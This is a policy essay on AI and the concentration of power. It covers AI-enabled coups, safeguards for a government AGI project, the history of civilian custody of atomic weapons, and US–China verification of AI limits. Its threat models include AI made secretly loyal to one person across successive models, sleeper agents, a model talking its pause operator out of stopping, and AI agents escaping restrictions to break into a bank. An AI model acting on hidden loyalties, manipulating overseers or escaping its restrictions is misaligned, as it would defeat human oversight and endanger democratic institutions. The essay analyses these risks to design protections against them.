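Aschenbrenner and Amodei worry that obedient robots could replace soldiers who might refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI more capable than the best human experts could replace officials and workers as well, and that this could let a handful of people, or even one, take over a democracy.

Soldiers can stop a coup by refusing orders. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, lawmakers got into the parliament building and voted it down within three hours. The commander of the special forces there later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not done it.

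Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 commanders, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, there is about a 1% chance that all 20 will obey. If AI systems that always obey replace 17 of them, the chance that everyone obeys rises to 51%. Real officers watch what others do, so their decisions are not independent, but replacing some of them still leaves fewer people who could refuse.

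The danger is most obvious in the armed forces. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a powerful enemy rushes to replace its soldiers with robots. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority. The head of state can then give an illegal order that the robots will carry out. A coup could succeed even if robots had replaced only part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

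A company's chief executive, or the director of a state-run project, could use a less visible method. Once AI did most of the research, either could order it to make the next model secretly loyal to one person, and that model could do the same to its successors. Eventually the armed forces might install one of these models. Researchers have already trained simple "sleeper agents" that hide their aims until they can act on them. Doing this to a leading model without colleagues noticing would be very difficult today, but it would be easier if AI had replaced those colleagues.

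An intelligence agency would have good reasons to restrict access to a model that excelled at hacking, persuasion and political strategy, but the few officials with access could use it against domestic opponents. They might not need loyal robots or a model with hidden loyalties to do so. Wider access would bring other risks. The 2026 forum post *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* argues that models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a government at a critical moment. It also predicts that other developers' models, and eventually open models, will gain the same abilities, in which case restricting one model would help only for a while.

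Forethought recommends that armed forces use AI from several developers, so that AI with one hidden loyalty could not control everything. Orders to large groups of autonomous weapons might need approval from several officers, and the weapons might never be allowed to fire on citizens at home. Independent auditors and lawmakers from all major parties should know what the best models can do. These checks would be weaker with a single project, because the auditors might have to rely on AI from the project they were auditing.

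A determined leader could abolish many of these rules, but Forethought argues that changing some of them, such as contract terms, requires another party's consent, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

Harris and Harris draw on the chain of command for nuclear weapons, but note that someone using an AI can ask it for almost anything, while the operator of a nuclear weapon chooses little beyond where to aim and whether to fire. They therefore suggest checking the instructions given to the AI and forbidding anyone to use a very persuasive model alone. They admit that this conflicts with secrecy, which requires a small group, and with speed, since every extra approval takes time.

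Other countries could also share custody. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says the possibility that the first AGI project leads to a world government is a reason to favour a project run by a coalition of democracies, with fixed voting shares and a time limit. A president could not easily turn a jointly controlled AGI against opponents at home. But spies would have more governments to infiltrate, and the members would have to agree before anyone could act in a crisis.

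### Safeguards for a state-run project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should run an AGI project, but proposes seven safeguards in case it does.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Regular tests, an emergency channel to the president, and protection for staff who object | Leaders may learn of a danger too late |
| Pauses | Fixed danger thresholds, and a right for any technical worker to stop training | Staff may see a danger but lack the authority to act |
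| Expert board | Power to refuse larger training runs and new internal uses | Managers under pressure may approve their own work |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety methods and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | People who manage a risk may understate it |
| Geopolitics division | Tracks China's progress and plans for crises, separately from the developers | Developers may exaggerate China's progress to justify haste |
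| Verification research | Develops ways to check whether a country is obeying limits on AI | Rivals that want to stop may be unable to prove that they have |
| Plan for automated research | Limits the authority of AI researchers and how much they may speed up the work | AI may work faster than people can check it |

The emergency channel would copy CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. The right to pause is based partly on Toyota's practice of letting anyone on the production line stop the line. One designated person would carry out the order to stop training and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case the model could talk them out of it. A longer pause would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final say.

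The board would also vote before training began, after the first stage of training, before the project used the model internally, and before it gave the model wider access. Each time, the developers would have to show that going ahead was safe, and approval would require more than a simple majority. The limit on automated research has a similar purpose. If AI made research 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

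The board's independence would be fragile. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing its members much like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. But in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of those commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no reason.

The proposal also largely does not address the concentration of power, although one of its crisis plans covers a coup by people inside the project. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe, not how the government used it. It could stop a model that disobeyed its operators, but it would have no clear power to stop one that followed a president's orders to help rig an election. A state-run project would therefore also need Forethought's safeguards.

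Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet prove a much more advanced model safe, so a project that followed these rules would probably have to pause. A president who had created the project to beat China would have a strong motive to weaken the rules.

### The fight over the atom

Congress had to choose a custodian for atomic energy after the Second World War, when the army controlled the bombs and the factories that made them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Interim Committee, which advised the president on atomic policy in 1945, as a precedent for civilian oversight. The precedent is weak because the secretary of war chaired the committee and its panel of four physicists had no vote.

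War Department lawyers drafted a bill based on the committee's plans, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945. The May–Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, and allowed serving officers to fill any of these posts. People who broke its secrecy rules could have gone to prison for up to ten years. May's committee planned only one day of hearings.

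Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb objected because they feared that officers would direct their research and that secrecy rules would stop them from discussing it. Leo Szilard and Harold Urey led the opposition, although Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi at first supported the bill. Groups of scientists from the wartime laboratories formed a federation, lobbied Congress and explained atomic energy to the press. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge.

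In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and senators tightened McMahon's bill. The final version created a committee to represent the armed forces and put a military officer in charge of the weapons division of the new Atomic Energy Commission. It also allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to harm the United States, and ended most atomic cooperation with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The commission, with five civilian members, took over from the army on 1 January 1947.

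Civilian control did little to limit the number of weapons. The American stockpile grew more than a hundredfold between 1949 and 1960, to over 18,000 bombs. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. Truman overruled them in January 1950. McMahon, who by then chaired the congressional committee overseeing the commission, had urged him to build the bomb.

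Civilian control did not guarantee safety either. The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons and also set the rules on radiation. It assured people living near its Nevada test site that the fallout was not dangerous, and critics came to see its rules as too weak. Congress abolished the commission in the 1970s and made a separate agency responsible for regulating nuclear power.

For a few years, civilian control did limit the military's access to finished bombs. In 1948 the armed forces asked for custody and Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. In 1951, during the Korean War, he gave the air force the nuclear cores for nine bombs. By the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

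A civilian agency could try a similar arrangement with AGI, keeping the weights and letting the Pentagon send it requests. But if the agency handed over the weights, it could never be sure of recovering every copy, whereas the commission could count the bombs it handed over and, at least in principle, ask for them back.

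## Can the United States and China agree on limits?

An agreement between the United States and China would ease the pressure for military control of AGI only if it convinced each government that the other was not secretly building a decisive lead. By early December 2026, the two had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, but they had not publicly agreed to limit AI development.

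### What an agreement has to guarantee

At most, an agreement can ensure that each government would discover cheating in time to respond. Arms-control specialists call the time a cheating country would need to get from its first violation to a usable weapon "breakout time". The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough uranium for one bomb.

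Suppose a country that broke an AI agreement would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead. If inspections took four months to reveal the breach and its rival needed three more to restart its own programme, the rival would have five months left. But if an intelligence explosion cut the 12 months to three, the same inspections would reveal the breach a month too late. The limits would therefore have to take effect well before AI could automate AI research.

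### How inspectors could check large training runs

Training a frontier model takes so many chips that it is hard to hide. Consider a run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 reporting order. If each chip can do 10^15 calculations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the run needs about 32,000 chips for three months. They would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as 35,000 American homes. Inspectors could check for such runs in four steps:

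1. They count the chips. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so each factory could report the serial number of every one. Owners would report where they installed or resold them, and inspectors would visit data centres without warning to compare the chips with the list.
2. They look for undeclared sites. Satellites can spot construction, cooling equipment and heat, while electricity records can show an unexplained load.
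3. They check what the chips did. The developer saves copies of the model during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Inspectors later pick a stretch of training at random, rerun it on the site's own computers, and see whether it produces the next copy. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system of this kind in 2023.
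4. They talk to the staff. A large project needs many engineers, and any of them might report a violation if the agreement offered private interviews, protection from punishment and somewhere safe to live.

Fingerprints would let inspectors confirm a developer's records without taking the weights away. But each government would still have to let its rival's experts into its most sensitive buildings, and would assume some were spies. Whistleblowers would also be more likely to come forward in the United States than in China, where the state could punish their families.

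### What could defeat the inspections

Better algorithms would gradually make the limits useless. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, the training run in the example would become much easier to hide.

| Years after the agreement | Chips needed for a three-month run | Power |
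|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 2 | 4,000 | 5.6 megawatts |
| 4 | 500 | 0.7 megawatts |

After four years, the cluster would fit in an ordinary office building. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would end up visiting universities and small companies. For this reason, a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 sets very low thresholds from the start. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and restrict research into more efficient training.

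Small errors in the chip count could also be serious. If inspectors lost track of 1% of the American chips in David Feith's estimate for 2026, about 69,000 would be missing, more than twice as many as the example requires. If they lost track of 1% of Huawei's output, at most 1,600 would be missing. New American chips would therefore be harder to account for than new Chinese ones, although nobody knows how many chips smugglers have already taken into China.

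Limits on training also don't cover the use of AIs that are already trained. In an intelligence explosion, much of the computing power might go to having these AIs do research rather than to training a new model. A country could obey every training limit while thousands of AIs worked on better algorithms. To catch this, inspectors would need to know what the AIs were working on, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

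AI might eventually make inspection easier. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could provide information and help monitor arms control agreements. But each government would have to trust the AI doing the monitoring, and would be unlikely to trust one that its rival had trained.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official talks had lapsed before 2026. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the last official AI dialogue took place in May 2024, under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

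Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The fact sheet that the White House published afterwards covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths, but does not mention AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Teams from the two countries discussed AI in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

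The September summit produced the year's firmest commitments on AI. The two governments' texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. They set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither side had explained which incidents would count or what it would have to tell the other. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

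Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations for the next summit on 10 November by saying that the United States expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. It does not present this as a joint commitment or mention military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails but did not describe any.

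Bessent made the claim about military decisions the next day in a CNBC interview, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the start of a war. He also did not say that a human had to make the decision, so an officer who had ten seconds to approve a list of 50 targets would be "involved".

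*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because a weapon looks the same from the outside whether a person or a program gave the order.

| Meeting | Written commitments on AI in both governments' accounts | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|
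| Beijing, May | None | China: the leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | United States: both sides will call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | None known | China: Xi called for AI to stay under human control. United States: Bessent said humans must be involved in military decisions |

An incident channel could prevent some dangerous misunderstandings. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that governments could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. If an American company's AI agents escaped their restrictions and broke into a Chinese bank, for instance, Beijing might suspect the NSA, and a quick explanation could stop it from retaliating. But neither government would learn from the channel whether the other was about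 to start an intelligence explosion.

### What each side would give up

Proposals for a broader agreement range from inspections to a worldwide halt. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. The new body would inspect and audit AI projects above a certain size or capability, and could restrict how developers used their models.

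The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed an international convention to govern the intelligence explosion. Once AI crossed a threshold set in advance, development would pause briefly while countries met to draft treaties. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, outlined a slower course called "Plan A". Under it, a strong international agreement would largely end the race and allow perhaps ten years of cautious development, with heavy spending on safety and security.

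*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) goes furthest, proposing that countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Countries would eventually use it to halt frontier development until researchers could justify confidence that it was safe to continue, which might take decades.

| Proposal | What the United States would give up | What China would give up |
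|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Secrecy about its largest projects, and some control over how companies use their models | The same, although it has fewer very large projects |
| Convention | Part of its lead during the pause, and the chance to write the rules alone | The chance to catch up during the pause, if it paused too |
| Agreed slowdown | Most of the advantage it expects from being ahead | The chance to overtake by moving faster |
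| Halt | Its lead in future models, and much of the income its AI companies expect | The chance to catch up at the frontier |

An inspection agency would require the least from the United States and China, but the IAEA is a poor precedent for controlling the two strongest powers. Countries without nuclear weapons must accept its inspections, whereas the United States and China choose which of their civilian sites to open, and the agency has never policed their weapons programmes. It also missed much of Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, because it mainly inspected sites that Iraq had declared.

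A convention would let governments wait until the danger was clearer before giving anything up, but it would leave them very little time to negotiate, possibly less than two months during an intelligence explosion. In 1945 delegates in San Francisco took two months to agree on the United Nations Charter, even though they began with a draft that the great powers had prepared.

A halt would be simpler to define than a slowdown, and might hurt China less than it seems. If Chinese leaders care more about putting existing AI into factories than about reaching AGI, they could continue with most of their plans. A halt would hurt American companies much more, since investors have paid for them to build far better models.

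Barnett and Scher also compare the halt with three other futures. In the first, the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In the second, the "Light-Touch" future, private companies continue much as they do today. In the third, threats of sabotage slow everyone down, as under MAIM. Barnett and Scher rate the danger in each by judgement rather than calculation.

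| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad outcome, such as a global dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings reflect Barnett and Scher's view that superintelligence built soon would probably escape human control. Someone who thought that unlikely would see less reason for a halt. Barnett and Scher reply that even sceptics should want the Off Switch, since it would also help against terrorism and other threats. But this assumes that countries manage to build it, which they admit would be difficult. Governments that tried to impose a halt and failed could still end up at war over it.

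### Who goes first?

The Baruch Plan shows how two rivals can want the same limits and still fail to agree on the order of steps. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect countries for secret work. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

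Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and then work out how to enforce the ban. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto.

Each plan's order of steps put most of the risk on one country. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union reveal its mines and factories and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The United States would have disarmed under Gromyko's plan with no reliable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. A better order might also have failed, since Stalin had already begun a crash programme to build a bomb.

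An AI agreement could fail in the same way. If China had to open its data centres while the United States kept training its best models, Chinese leaders would see another Baruch Plan. If the United States had to stop training before it could inspect anything, Congress would probably object, as Baruch would have. Destroying existing models would be even harder than destroying the bombs would have been in 1946, because nobody could be sure that every copy of a model was gone.

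The two countries could avoid part of this problem by limiting future training instead of existing models, and by inspecting each other at the same time. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles worked roughly like this. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles, inspected each other's, and destroyed nearly 2,700 over three years. It helped that both already had large arsenals and that neither depended on those missiles for its survival. The United States and China are closer in AI than the superpowers were in atomic weapons in 1946, so simultaneous steps are more realistic. But even a six-month lead would be worth protecting if an intelligence explosion seemed near.

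### The sceptics' case

Countries have broken arms-control treaties. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections, and then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In AI research, as in biology, the same people and equipment can do peaceful or dangerous work. A country might also gain much more by cheating on an AI treaty, which is why Aschenbrenner doubts that any such treaty would last.

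China has reasons to distrust the United States too. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. A new president could also withdraw from an AI agreement. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought the United States wanted the September talks because it feared losing its lead, and expected it to tighten controls on Chinese AI anyway.

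On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. But Chinese leaders may doubt that the United States wants mutual limits while it imposes one-sided limits on China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to strain relations. Trump himself said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times.

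### What rivals can agree on anyway

Some agreements need little trust because a country gains nothing by breaking them. China would be safer if it stopped its own AI from launching nuclear weapons by mistake, even if the United States did not do the same. Neither government wants terrorists to use AI to make a virus. The Center for International Security and Strategy considers biological misuse a reason to keep talking while the two countries compete. Xiao, its deputy director, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. The South China Morning Post reported that a commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, took a similar position and warned against an "AI Iron Curtain".

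A Cold War agreement supports this view. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. They went on spying and building weapons, but their navies had fewer dangerous encounters. Neither side had to reveal a secret, and each could see at once when the other broke the rules.

However, even a simple channel works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need to talk regularly before an emergency begins. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the September summit brought no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued the working groups it created because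 they could keep disputes from escalating.

Narrow agreements would largely fail to reduce the fear that a rival has a secret lead, which is the main reason for military control. In the game models, a country that expects its rival to race usually does best by racing too, and a promise to report accidents would not change that expectation much. Sharing methods for testing AI models could help a little more, because inspectors would need some of the same methods to enforce a limit. But inspectors would also need access to data centres, and neither government has publicly offered to let the other inspect its own.
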